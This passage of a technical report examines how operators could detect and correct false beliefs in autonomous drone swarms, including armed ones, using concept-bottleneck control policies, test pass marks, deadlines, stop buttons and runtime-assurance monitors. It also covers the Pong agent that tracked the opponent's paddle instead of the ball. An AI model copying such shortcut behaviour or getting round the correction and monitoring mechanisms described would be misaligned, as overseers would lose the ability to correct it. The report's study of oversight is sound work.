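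### From phrases to pass marks

Each of the directive's phrases can be rewritten as a requirement that a swarm could fail to meet. The numbers here are invented, and a real program would derive its own from the mission.

| Phrase | Testable version for the search drones |
| --- | --- |
| Readily understandable to trained operators | After the standard course and 30 seconds with the display, operators can say where each drone will search next and which estimate that depends on, in 9 cases out of 10 |
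| Transparent feedback on system status | The display shows each drone's estimate of the foot team's direction and flags any estimate more than 10 seconds old |
| Clear procedures to deactivate functions | Within 15 seconds of the operator's decision to stop, every drone in contact is hovering or landing, in 19 cases out of 20 |

A swarm could pass all three tests and still leave half the valley unsearched, because none of them requires the operator to correct an error. The central requirement should therefore be that when testers give the swarm a false belief, the operator restores the mission in time and without making anything worse, in at least a stated share of trials. This follows the guidebook's advice to specify what a system should do, not how it should do it. A company could meet the requirement with a display of concepts, better video or a method not yet invented.

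An outcome test shows that operators fail but not why. To learn that, testers have to split the intervention into steps.

### Five steps and a deadline

In the flooded valley, a successful correction would go like this:

1. **Notice** that something is wrong. The operator sees that no drone is searching the west.
2. **Identify the cause.** All six drones hold the value "moving west" for the foot team, and it is false.
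3. **Choose a correction.** The operator decides to change the value to "moving east" on all six drones, and not just to send drone 4 across the river.
4. **Deliver it in time.** The change reaches every drone while there is enough battery left to search the west.
5. **The swarm changes as intended, without new harm.** The drones cross the river without colliding, and none of them abandons a casualty it has just found in the east.

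The times of the steps must add up to less than the time available, *T*:

*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ + *t*₅ < *T*

*T* runs from when the swarm begins to act on the error to the last moment when a correction could still prevent the harm. For an operator-supervised weapon, that moment comes before damage becomes unacceptable.

Suppose the drones turn east with 25 minutes of battery left and need 16 minutes to search the west and fly home. *T* is then 9 minutes. Suppose also that the operator takes 4 minutes to notice the problem, 2 to find the cause and 1 to choose a correction, which takes half a minute to deliver, and that the swarm takes 1 minute to move across the river. The total is 8.5 minutes, so the search succeeds with half a minute to spare. A tester who started the clock when the operator noticed the problem would record 4.5 minutes and wrongly conclude that half of *T* was left.

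Averages can also mislead. If the total averages 8.5 minutes, some operators will take 10 minutes, and their missions will fail. Testers should time whole interventions and count how many finish within *T*.

Sometimes *T* is too short for any interface to help. The guidebook gives the example of missile defence, where an operator may have no time to respond effectively or may trust the machine blindly.

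### Why good steps can make a poor whole

The second condition concerns the probability that an intervention succeeds. This is the probability that the operator notices the problem, multiplied by the probability that they find the cause once they have noticed it, and so on for each later step, given success in all the steps before it.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that operators notice the error in 90 percent of missions. They find the cause in 80 percent of the missions where they notice the error, and choose a suitable correction in 90 percent of the missions where they find the cause. Of the suitable corrections, 95 percent arrive in time.

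0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.62

Each figure would look acceptable in its own test report, but in 38 missions out of 100 the drones would not receive a suitable correction in time. If the swarm then responds as intended 95 percent of the time, overall success falls to about 0.58. To reach 0.9 overall with five equally reliable steps, each step would have to succeed about 98 percent of the time.

Improving the weakest step helps most. Halving the failures to find the cause, from 20 percent to 10, raises the four-step figure from 0.62 to 0.69. Halving either the failures to notice or the unsuitable choices gives 0.65. Even a radio link with no late deliveries gives only 0.65. A contractor may still prefer to improve the radio, because engineers know how to do that and the result is easy to demonstrate.

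The calculation is only as good as the conditions under which testers measured each number. The strategy-game players who looked for an AI's faults knew it had some, so their scores might help estimate the second step, but not the first. The steps also share a time limit, so an operator who takes 7 minutes to notice the empty west has 2 minutes left for everything else. A longer explanation could make the operator more likely to find the cause but also make the correction late. Multiplying results from five separate laboratory studies would not account for this, so the same operators should go through the whole sequence.

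The product also covers only missions in which something is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 missions involve a false belief, operators who notice 90 percent of the errors catch 45. If they also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other 950 missions, they add 95 false alarms, and about two thirds of all their alarms are false. A requirement therefore needs another pass mark for how often operators damage a mission that was going well. Without it, a company could improve its detection score by making operators suspicious of everything.

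### When a correct order comes too early

The deadline sets the latest useful moment for a correction, but with some swarms there is also an earliest one. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) studied "neglect benevolence", their term for the idea that an operator may do better to let a swarm settle after one order before giving the next.

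In the experiment, 21 people each guided 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square in search of 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found few. When the operator ordered a new heading, each robot got the direction wrong by a random amount, which simulated navigation error. Every two seconds, each robot then averaged its heading with those of its neighbours. After several rounds the errors largely cancelled out and the robots moved together. Another order, even one that repeated the same heading, brought back the random errors and restarted the averaging.

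Every participant completed one mission without delay, one with a 10-second delay in each direction, and one with the same delay plus a display of the robots' predicted positions.

| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |

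Connectivity is a measure from network theory that falls to zero when a swarm splits into separate groups. With the delay, people waited to see the effect of one order before giving another, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence.

The evidence is indirect, however, because nobody told participants how long to wait, and the delay also left them with an outdated picture of the robots. Participants found significantly fewer targets with the delay than without it, so a better-connected swarm did not mean a more successful mission. With the predictive display, the number of targets found did not differ significantly from the number without delay, but 21 people are too few to show that the two are equal.

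The same research group later defined the idea formally in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) compared people's timing with the best possible timing for diverting a swarm from one formation to another. People learned to come close to the best timing, and displays that showed the robots' state of agreement could improve their performance.

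In the valley, the operator might correct the drones' belief, see no drone in the west 20 seconds later and conclude that the correction had failed. The operator might then redraw the search area. Each order is sensible on its own, but the second makes the drones start dividing up the area again in mid-air, which delays their response to the first and uses battery they need for the search.

Testers can check for this by giving the same correction at several intervals after an earlier order and comparing the outcomes. The display should also show whether the swarm is still carrying out the last order. How long a swarm needs to settle depends on its software, and one that receives its tasks from a central dispatcher may need almost no time. In an emergency, such as when armed drones are approaching the wrong vehicle, the operator should not wait for the swarm to settle before ordering a stop.

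### What to measure, and against what

For each step, testers need a measure, something to compare it with, and some wariness of the easier measure that tends to replace it.

| Step | Measure | Comparison | Easier but wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Planted errors reported, time taken and false alarms | Same display without explanations | Satisfaction with the display |
| Identify the cause | False value and affected drones named correctly | Placebo explanation | Predicting the drones' next move |
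| Choose a correction | Choices that fix the mission when testers simulate the rest of it | Operator who can only stop the swarm | Trust in the system |
| Deliver in time | Corrections that reach every intended drone before the deadline | Simple stop button over the same link | Time taken to press the button |
| Swarm changes as intended | Missions restored, and new harm caused | Same mission with a stop, and with no intervention | The new value appearing on the screen |

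A placebo explanation is as long as a real one and appears in the same place, but it contains nothing useful. An example is "Drone 3 turned east in accordance with its search rule". Any text might make operators look harder at drone 3 or feel more confident. If they find the cause as often with the placebo as with the real explanation, the real explanation's content isn't helping them. Comparing the real explanation only with a blank space would not show this.

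The stop button is a demanding baseline for belief correction because it is simple, quick and hard to get wrong. For an armed swarm, stopping may prevent nearly all the harm that correcting a belief would prevent, with less risk of sending every drone to the wrong place. Stopping would work much less well for the search drones, because they would hover in place instead of finding people. A company that offers belief correction should show that it works better than the stop button on the mission in question.

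Satisfaction is a poor substitute measure, although it is the most tempting one because a questionnaire is easy to run. An operator could be satisfied with six drones flying in good order even if they were over the wrong side of a valley. The guidebook also states that evaluating people and autonomous systems as a team takes more than surveys of users' opinions. Prediction is a better measure, but the radiologists' results suggest that an operator can predict a mistake without recognising it as one.

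Testers should keep the planted errors secret from the contractor. The guidebook cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If every test involved a foot team crossing a bridge, the contractor could add a bridge alarm and pass without making operators any better at noticing other errors.

### When the link is down

Without a link, an operator who notices the error, finds its cause and chooses the right correction still has no chance of success. If the link is down for all of the time available for correction in a fifth of missions, the four-step figure of 0.62 drops to 0.49, however good the display is. Losing the link is ordinary for a swarm, as Adams and colleagues found with OFFSET's robots, which needed a line of sight to a base station.

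The Department of Defense's directive mentions jamming and degraded communications only in its definition of "failure". Because it also requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, a reviewer can fairly ask what a swarm does when nobody can reach it. The operator cannot meet the requirement once contact is lost, so limits set before launch have to meet it instead.

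Those limits should depend on things a drone can check without using the estimate that may be wrong. The rule "Search the side the foot team is not taking" fails in the valley whether or not the drones have radio contact. "Leave neither side of the river unsearched for more than 10 minutes" would have sent some drones west, regardless of their estimate of the foot team's route. For armed drones, a limit might forbid any attack that the operator had not approved before losing contact. Some missions would fail as a result, and an enemy with a jammer could exploit the limit, so commanders have to decide beforehand how many failed missions they will accept to reduce wrong attacks.

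The guidebook describes a suitable mechanism, runtime assurance, in which a simpler program monitors the autonomous software and can force it into a safe state. It also tells testers to check what happens when a system expects a person to intervene and nobody does. For a swarm, they could cut the link at each of the five steps in turn. A cut may cause the most trouble halfway through delivery, when three drones have the corrected value and three do not.

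Reconnection needs a test as well. A correction held for four minutes until the link returns may be false by the time it arrives if the foot team has turned round again. Each correction could carry an expiry time, after which the drones discard it and prompt the operator to confirm.

### How far official test guidance goes

*A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) argues that testing has focused on the technical product and not on how it works with its operators. The Department of Defense has begun to address this in *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which names calibrated trust, emergent behaviour and human-machine teaming among the areas where testing is critical.

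The most useful official list of measures is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests. It tells testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when the system leaves its expected range of performance. This is relevant to finding the cause. Testers must also evaluate whether users can "recognize and react to unexpected" behaviour to prevent bad outcomes. "Recognize" covers noticing, but "react" has to cover choosing a correction, delivering it and getting the intended response, so a poor result would not show which of these had failed. The manual also calls for measuring how quickly the system responds to the user, which is part of delivery.

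The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so a company that trained its swarm by reinforcement learning could argue that the manual's measures do not bind it. A reviewer can still write those measures into the contract, because how well an operator recognises strange behaviour does not depend on how engineers trained the network.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) takes a broader approach in *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), where human-systems testing evaluates whether AI helps people observe their environment, orient themselves in it, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. This sequence matches the order of the five steps fairly well, but the definition has no deadline and does not mention new harm.

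For systems with a supervisor who steps in when necessary, the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends testing whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the human, and whether the human responds effectively. That test works for a failing motor, but in the valley the system would not have sent an alert, so a test that begins with one would skip the step at which the mission was lost. The guidebook's separate advice to measure situational awareness would help, because testers can ask operators what the swarm is doing and why without warning them of a fault.

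The guidebook is strongest on timing. It recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts check whether harm could come from giving each control action, withholding it, giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or continuing it for too long or too short a time. "Too early" covers neglect benevolence. In one case study, a team applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory safety processes but before flight testing. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some handoffs between human and machine were ambiguous. Because the method produces scenarios without probabilities, testers can use it to choose which corrections to mistime, but not to estimate how often operators will mistime them.

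Together, these documents touch on all five steps, with the least coverage of choosing the right correction. They leave the deadline and the pass marks to each program. The guidebook argues that policy should not fix metrics, because they soon go out of date and encourage companies to design around them. That is reasonable for rules that must cover everything from a mine-hunting submarine to a drone swarm. But the guidebook is not a directive, and its worked examples on swarms are still only planned, so a company has to meet a specific deadline or pass mark only if the buyer puts one in the contract.

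## How a concept-based control policy works and how a correction changes it

A swarm can pass a test with planted false beliefs only if its operator can find and change those beliefs. A concept-based control policy makes both possible in principle, because the robot's actions depend on named concepts that the operator can read and overwrite. Zabounidis and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built such a policy for teams of robots playing tag. Correcting all of its concepts raised the win rate of two real robots from 25 to 95 percent. However, a computer program made the corrections, and correcting only some of the concepts helped less or not at all.

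The paper lists four defense funders: DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Army Research Laboratory. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, also supported the work.

### From observation to action

The idea comes from image classification, where Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed "concept bottleneck models" in 2020. For example, a network of this kind that grades arthritis from a knee scan first estimates the joint spacing and identifies any bone spurs. These concepts are called a bottleneck because the network can use only them to determine the grade.

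Zabounidis and colleagues put the same bottleneck in the middle of a control policy. Each robot runs its own copy, which goes through these steps many times during a game:

1. The robot *a* receives an observation, *z*ₐ.
2. The first part of the network, the encoder *π*₁, converts the observation into a list of unlabelled numbers, *x*. It also keeps a memory of earlier observations.
3. The concept layer, *c*, predicts the value of each concept from *x*.
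4. An optional residual layer, *r*, computes further numbers from the same *x*. These have no names.
5. The last part of the network, *π*₂, chooses an action, *u*ₐ, from the concepts and the residual.

As a formula:

*π*(*u*ₐ | *z*ₐ) = *π*₂(*c*(*x*) + *r*(*x*)), where *x* = *π*₁(*z*ₐ)

The left side is the probability that the control policy assigns to an action, given what the robot observes. The plus sign here joins the two lists end to end rather than adding their values, so with *j* concept values and *k* residual values, *π*₂ receives *j* + *k* numbers.

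Zabounidis and colleagues call a control policy "hard" if it has no residual (*k* = 0) and "soft" if it has one. The residual is useful because people seldom think of every concept a robot needs. The engineers of the search drones might include the foot team's direction and forget the wind. The drones could then take the wind into account only through a residual, but the operator would be unable to read or correct whatever else came through it.

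### How training ties the concepts to their names

A number inside a network does not stand for "moving west" just because an engineer has labelled it that way. Training has to connect the two. Zabounidis and colleagues did this by penalising wrong concept predictions as well as rewarding good play:

*L*(*θ*) = *Ê*ₜ[log *π*(*u*ₐ | *z*ₐ) *Â*ₜ] − *L*ᶜ(*θ*)

*θ* is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, and training searches for values of *θ* that make *L* as large as possible. *Ê*ₜ is an average over the time steps *t* of the training games. *Â*ₜ, the advantage, estimates how much better an action turned out than the control policy's usual result in that situation. If the advantage is positive, *L* grows as the action becomes more probable, so training tends to make actions that worked better than usual more probable. The actual training method also limits how far each update can change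 the network and adds a bonus for exploration.

The second term subtracts the errors in the concepts:

*L*ᶜ(*θ*) = Σᵢ *e*(*v*ᵢ, *v̂*ᵢ)

*v*ᵢ is the true value of concept *i*, *v̂*ᵢ is the predicted value, and *e* measures the error. The error is the mean squared difference for numbers, such as distances, and the focal loss for categories, such as left or right. The focal loss keeps rare categories from having too little effect on training. The researchers gave the concept errors a weight of 10.

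The true values come from an oracle, a program that calculates them from each observation. This is easy in a simulated game, where the program can work out every distance and angle. For the search drones, somebody would have to supply the foot team's true direction for every training image.

The residual can undermine this arrangement. If it also contains the foot team's direction, *π*₂ can use that copy instead of the concept. Zabounidis and colleagues tried to prevent this by "whitening" the concept and residual values, which means transforming them to remove the correlations between them. This is meant to leave the residual with only the information that the concepts lack. They whitened the values only partially because full whitening made training unstable.

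Whitening also misses some relationships. For example, if a concept is equally often −1, 0 or 1 and the residual contains its square, their correlation is zero, yet the residual still reveals whether the concept is 0. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on image classification by much of the same group, acknowledges this weakness.

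### What happens when somebody overwrites a value

To correct the control policy, an operator or oracle replaces the predicted concepts with a new list, *v̄*, in which the wrong values are now right:

*π*(*u*ₐ | *z*ₐ, *v̄*) = *π*₂(*v̄* + *r*(*x*))

Only *c*(*x*) has changed from the first formula. Suppose a search drone gives a probability of 0.9 that the foot team is moving west and 0.1 that it is moving east, and the operator changes these to 0 and 1. If the drone has no residual, *π*₂ now chooses the action it would have chosen had the drone read the images correctly, and the drone turns west without the operator having to give it a new route.

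If the policy has a residual, the correction leaves *r*(*x*) unchanged. The images that caused the concept layer's error may also have affected the residual. In that case, *π*₂ receives "east" from the concept and something like "west" from the residual, and the drone may continue as before.

The correction does not change the encoder or its memory either. At the next time step the network predicts every concept again and will probably repeat its mistake. An operator who changed the value once would therefore correct the drone for only one time step, unless the software held the new value. The interface would also have to send the change to all six drones, since each runs its own copy of the network. Zabounidis and colleagues did not have to solve these problems, because their oracle intervened at every time step.

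The researchers checked in simulation that the concepts affect behaviour in the way their names suggest. When they forced the concept for the attackers' strategy to "left" or "right", the defenders moved to that side. When they forced the concept for "opponent within reach" to "yes", the robots tried to tag far more often. When they made both defenders pursue the same opponent, the team won fewer games. An operator could do similar damage by sending one value to a whole swarm. For example, all six search drones should agree on where the foot team is going, but they should not all search the same sector.

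### The tag game

In the game, a team of attackers plays against an equally large team of defenders, and the attackers win if any of them reaches the goal. A robot can tag an opponent that is close by and in front of it, which removes the opponent from play. The defenders win if they tag every attacker or if time runs out. Only the defenders learned. The attackers followed one of three scripts, with some random variation.

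The defenders observed every robot's position, velocity and orientation, and whether it had been tagged, but received no camera images. The concepts summarised these observations from each defender's point of view.

| Concept | What it records | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | Whether an opponent is near enough and far enough in front to tag | Yes or no for each opponent |
| Strategy | Which script the attacking team is following | Left, right or random |
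| Target | Which opponent to pursue | One opponent |
| Orientation | The angle to an opponent | A number for each opponent |
| Position | The distance to an opponent | A number for each opponent |

The hard control policy had all five concepts and no residual. The soft policy had only Range, Strategy and Target, plus a residual of 23 to 78 numbers, depending on team size. A baseline had no concepts, so everything passed through 128 unnamed numbers.

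Zabounidis and colleagues trained each version for 10 million time steps with teams of two, three and five robots. To measure win rates, they trained each version twice from different random starting points (seeds) and ran 100 simulated episodes with each trained policy. They used five seeds to compare how quickly the two-robot teams learned.

The two-robot versions then ran for 20 episodes on small wheeled Khepera IV robots in a six-foot (1.8-metre) square play area. They had no further training, although the real robots moved differently from the simulated ones. A motion-capture system, which tracks objects precisely with cameras around the room, supplied the positions and orientations.

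| Setting | Control policy | Win rate without correction | Win rate with every concept corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | Hard | 0.83 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.01) |
| | Soft | 0.51 (0.35) | 0.55 (0.09) |
| | Baseline | 0.19 (0.07) | – |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | Hard | 0.74 (0.01) | 0.80 (0.01) |
| | Soft | 0.55 (0.31) | 0.57 (0.27) |
| | Baseline | 0.16 (0.06) | – |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | Hard | 0.78 (0.04) | 0.86 (0.01) |
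| | Soft | 0.32 (0.01) | 0.40 (0.01) |
| | Baseline | 0.31 (0.04) | – |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | Hard | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| | Soft | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| | Baseline | 0.35 | – |

The numbers in parentheses are standard deviations across seeds. They are large for the soft control policy in the smaller games, where one seed might do nearly as well as the hard version and the other much worse. With five robots a side, the soft policy failed to learn and did about as well as the baseline.

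The hard control policy won significantly more simulated games than the other two at every team size, even though its network could pass on only a few concepts. The researchers had chosen concepts that contained the information a defender needs, and the penalty for wrong predictions forced the network to learn them, whereas the baseline had to learn them from wins and losses.

Correction made little difference in simulation. Its largest effect, a gain of 0.08 in the games with five robots per side, was not statistically significant. The hard control policy's concepts were mostly correct there, so the oracle had little to fix.

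### From 5 wins to 19

With real robots, the hard control policy won 5 of its 20 episodes without correction and 19 with it. This was the only statistically significant improvement from correction in the experiment.

Its predictions had become very poor. It got Strategy wrong about half the time and Target wrong 92 percent of the time, although there were only two opponents to choose from. The typical error in Orientation (the root mean squared error) rose from about 18 degrees in simulation to about 107. A program that always answered "straight ahead" would have a typical error of about 104 degrees if opponents were equally likely to be in any direction.

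Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that the encoder caused most of this problem because it had been trained on simulated robots with different dynamics. Bad sensors do not seem to be the cause, since the motion-capture system gave the network every robot's position. Correcting the concepts of the hard control policy bypasses the encoder. The result suggests that *π*₂ had learned to play the game well and needed only the right inputs.

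The soft control policy won 2 episodes without correction and none with it. That difference is too small to show that correction did harm, but correction clearly did not restore the team's performance. The researchers suspect the cause was the residual, which came from the same faulty encoder and which the oracle could not correct.

Another possible explanation is that the soft control policy had no concepts for Orientation or Position, so the oracle could not correct those either. The experiment changed the residual and the set of concepts together, so it cannot separate their effects. A fairer test would give the soft control policy all five concepts and compare it with the hard one. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a training method intended to keep corrections effective as the residual grows, but tests it on prediction tasks, not control.

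A concept-based control policy can do worse than a crude one when nobody is available to correct it. The baseline won 7 episodes, more than either of the others won without correction. It had learned to drive in circles while constantly trying to tag, whatever its opponents did. This was a poor way to play, but misjudging the opponents could not make it worse. Similarly, in the flooded valley, drones that swept both sides in a fixed pattern would have searched the west, because their route would not depend on the foot team.

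### Why correcting some concepts can leave a team no better off

Zabounidis and colleagues also had the oracle correct only some of the hard control policy's concepts in the games with two robots a side.

| Concepts corrected | Simulation | Real robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Range, Strategy and Target | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| All except Strategy | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Orientation and Position | 0.78 | 0.80 |
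| All five | 0.84 | 0.95 |

With three concepts corrected, the robots won 4 of 20 episodes (the 0.20 in the second row), compared with 5 with no correction. A difference of one episode is not evidence that the corrections made the robots worse. But correcting those three concepts perfectly at every time step produced no visible benefit, while correcting the other two raised the total to 16 wins.

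One reason is that the defenders' actions depended mostly on Orientation and Position. When the researchers trained hard control policies without these two concepts, the win rate in simulation fell from 0.83 to 0.23. With only these two, it was 0.80. A robot that has the right target but misjudges its direction by 107 degrees will still drive the wrong way.

The concepts also overlap. An opponent is within Range only if it is close and in front, which Position and Orientation also record. If the oracle corrects Range to "yes" while Position still places the opponent across the room, *π*₂ receives contradictory values. Its training probably included few such combinations, so it has had little chance to learn which value to follow.

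Correcting a concept can also affect later predictions, because the robots then move differently and give the encoder different observations. The robots won 12 episodes when the oracle corrected every concept except Strategy, but 16 when it corrected only Orientation and Position. Zabounidis and colleagues report that correcting Range and Target made the predictions of Strategy worse. They add that the robots collided more often when the oracle corrected only Orientation and Position, which made opponents easier to tag. The four-episode difference could also be due to chance.

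The search drones could have the same problem. Suppose they had also wrongly classified the west as already searched. An operator who corrected the foot team's direction would see no change, because this second error would still keep the drones in the east. The operator might conclude that the correction was wrong and undo it.

The concepts that mattered most in the tag game were also the hardest for a person to supply. An operator can say that the attackers are going left, but can't keep typing in the angle and distance from each defender to each opponent while all of them are moving. Adding strategy to the other four concepts raised the total from 12 wins to 19, but it helped only when the numbers were also right.

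### What the oracle did for the operator

No human operator took part in the experiment. The oracle used motion-capture data to correct every mistaken value at every time step. It therefore did the first four of the five steps in a successful intervention, from noticing the error to delivering the correction, perfectly and without delay. The experiment tested only the fifth step, whether the robots would then do better.

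The oracle also calculated the true values from the same kind of data that the robots received, which no operator in the field could do. If engineers had such a program for the search drones, they could install it on the drones instead of using the concept layer's predictions. An operator is useful when outside evidence contradicts the swarm's data or calculations, but the experiment included no such case.

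Some later work involves people, though not as supervisors of a moving team. *Transferring Expert Cognitive Models to Social Robots via Agentic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a robot that decides whether to step into a conversation. A person corrected the value of one concept, "Deny Changes", from 5 to 0, and the robot's decision changed from wrong to right. The researchers had already selected cases in which the decision was wrong and identified the concept responsible, so the person did not have to notice the error or find its cause.

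*Measuring What Matters* (2026) better illustrates the difference between an oracle and a fallible corrector, using a synthetic task in which models classify imaginary robots. In one setting, a concept bottleneck model was right 84.5 percent of the time without corrections.

| Source of corrections | At most one concept corrected | All uncertain concepts corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 91.8% | 92.0% |
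| Expert | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.6% |

The expert corrections helped, but less than perfect corrections did, and correcting more concepts removed some of the benefit. The language model's corrections left accuracy slightly lower than no corrections. Correcting more concepts could plausibly reduce the benefit for swarms too, since each value an operator changes is another chance to introduce an error. Correcting everything appears best in the tag experiment only because its oracle never made a mistake.

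In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained a concept layer that recognised objects and their states in recorded robot tasks with a mean accuracy of 91.9 percent. This accuracy is a good basis for a display, but it does not measure whether anyone could use the display to correct the errors in the other 8 percent.

### Changing a value to find out what it does

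Researchers have overwritten concepts more often to study a team than to correct it. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained teams of simulated agents whose actions depended entirely on their concepts, with no residual. He then replaced concept values with uninformative ones and measured how much reward the team lost.

In a cooking game, one pair of agents divided the work: one fetched tomatoes, and the other carried dishes and delivered soup. When Grupen removed each agent's information about its partner, their reward collapsed. The same change had no effect on another pair, who cooked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen. The method therefore distinguished agents that coordinated from agents that only worked in the same room. He also altered the concepts one at a time and found that the first pair depended almost entirely on which way the partner was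 facing.

In another of his games, agents pick fruit, which grows only if somebody cleans a river. One agent watched another, which cleaned the river, to decide when to go for the fruit. Changing the first agent's concepts took away that information, so it got in a third agent's way and collided with it. The rewards of both agents fell, as if they had been cooperating, although they had not. When an operator corrects a swarm, a wrong value on one robot can therefore harm another robot that does not use that value.

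Work on agent teams since then has mostly used the computer game StarCraft II. Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reported strong win rates and described how an expert could raise a concept's probability from 0.1 to 1, but they did not report win rates after such a correction. Their concepts are in the part of the network that combines the agents' separate estimates during training. After training, each agent acts on its own estimate, so overwriting a concept during a mission would probably not change what any agent does.

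*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed concepts inside each agent's decision process and measured the effect of forcing one on or off. The three units normally won every game against five enemies. The table gives the results for five of the 11 concepts tested, with 10 games per setting.

| Concept | Games won when forced off | Games won when forced on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third enemy | 0 | 3 |
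| The agent's own state | 0 | 6 |
| First enemy | 1 | 2 |
| Direction of movement | 1 | 7 |
| Second teammate | 9 | 9 |

These concepts evidently affect the agents' behaviour, some far more than others. But the researchers forced the concept values regardless of whether they were true, and the team was already winning every game, so it could only get worse. The test therefore does not show that correcting an error would restore a failing team's performance.

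The concept names are also less reliable than those in the tag game. The agents learned their concepts without human labels, and the researchers later named each concept after the part of the observation it was most closely connected with. Learning without labels saves a lot of work, but an operator who switches off "third enemy" may also switch off something else.

*Prism* (2026) applies a similar test to a single agent that plays the board game Go. Replacing the concept that the agent had assigned to a position with a different one changed the agent's move in 69.4 percent of 2,500 trials. An unchanged move is not necessarily a fault, since two concepts can call for the same move, but to an operator it would look the same as a failed correction.

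### When the belief is true and the rule is wrong

Some faults lie in how a control policy uses its concepts, and correcting a concept's value cannot fix them. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example with SCoBots, agents that play Atari video games in readable stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen, the second calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed, and a decision tree then chooses the action. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so a person can follow how the agent reached each move. The researchers left out a residual in their experiments to keep the agents understandable.

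The SCoBots did about as well as or better than ordinary neural networks on all nine games tested, averaged over three seeds. Their decision tree for Pong, a simple version of table tennis, exposed a previously unknown fault. The agent was largely ignoring the ball and following the opponent's paddle. This worked because that paddle was programmed to follow the ball, so the two were nearly always at the same height. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agent played no better than one that moved at random. Ordinary networks failed in the same way, although maps of what influenced their decisions had highlighted the ball.

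The agent had the correct position for the opponent's paddle but was wrong to rely on it, so overwriting a concept during the game would not have solved the problem. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of concepts and retrained the agent, which could then play with or without a visible opponent. Directive 3000.09 already provides for this kind of correction, which engineers make between missions.

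The search drones' failure in the valley could be either kind. If they misread which way the foot team was walking, an operator can correct the value. But suppose the team really was walking west towards the bridge, and the concept recorded only the direction of its last few steps. Then the value would be true, and the rule that a team walking west will search the west would be wrong. An operator could still get the right result by entering "east", but that false value might cause other errors.

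These cases are easier to tell apart when the policy's final stage is readable. *ConceptTree* (2026) uses a decision tree over named concepts to choose which skill an object-handling robot uses next. In the tag robots, *π*₂ is an ordinary neural network, so their operator could read the concepts but not the rule that turns them into an action.

How much an operator's corrections help also depends on which concepts the policy uses. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method that picks the concepts most relevant to an agent's decisions. The researchers cut training short so that the agents would make mistakes, then corrected a random selection of concepts. In MiniGrid, which consists of simple navigation puzzles, agents using this method earned 87 percent more reward after correction than agents using the best alternative selection method. The gain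 was 40 percent in a pole-balancing task, but only 4 percent in the Atari game Pong and 0.5 percent in Boxing, another Atari game.

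## Where concept explanations meet the requirement and where they fall short

Of the five steps in a successful intervention, a concept-based control policy helps most with finding the cause of an error and choosing a correction. It does little to help an operator notice the error, and it becomes less useful as the number of robots grows and conditions become unfamiliar. Much of the evidence comes from image classification, because few researchers have tested corrections on robots and hardly any have tested them with a person supervising a team of robots.

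### The best case for concepts

In the flooded valley, the operator reads "foot team moving west" on the display and changes it to "moving east". Because the operator can correct the concept directly on the display, they don't have to work out which command would make up for the error. Most other explanations leave the operator with more work. For example, Oregon State's reward bars exposed a fault in the tank's estimates, but users could not correct it by moving a bar.

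People can also check an explanation that they can overwrite, by changing the value in a simulator and seeing whether the drones respond.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that people can use concepts to give a model new information as well as to fix its mistakes. A radiologist can tell a model that a patient has bone spurs, but could hardly convey this by editing the pixels of an X-ray. In the valley, the operator might learn by phone that the foot team has crossed the bridge, and a concept-based control policy lets the operator enter that fact. The message is also short, so it could get through a radio link too weak for video.

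Concepts help least with noticing, because a false value looks as plausible on the screen as a true one.

### Leakage

Suppose a drone outputs a probability for the concept "foot team moving west". It outputs 0.97 in clear air and 0.91 in mist, and the display shows both as "west". During training, the rest of the network learned to fly the drone high at 0.97 and low at 0.91, because flying low in mist earned more reward. The probability therefore also encodes the weather, which the concept's name doesn't indicate. If the operator correctly confirms in mist that the team is moving west, the software sets the value to 1 and the drone climbs.

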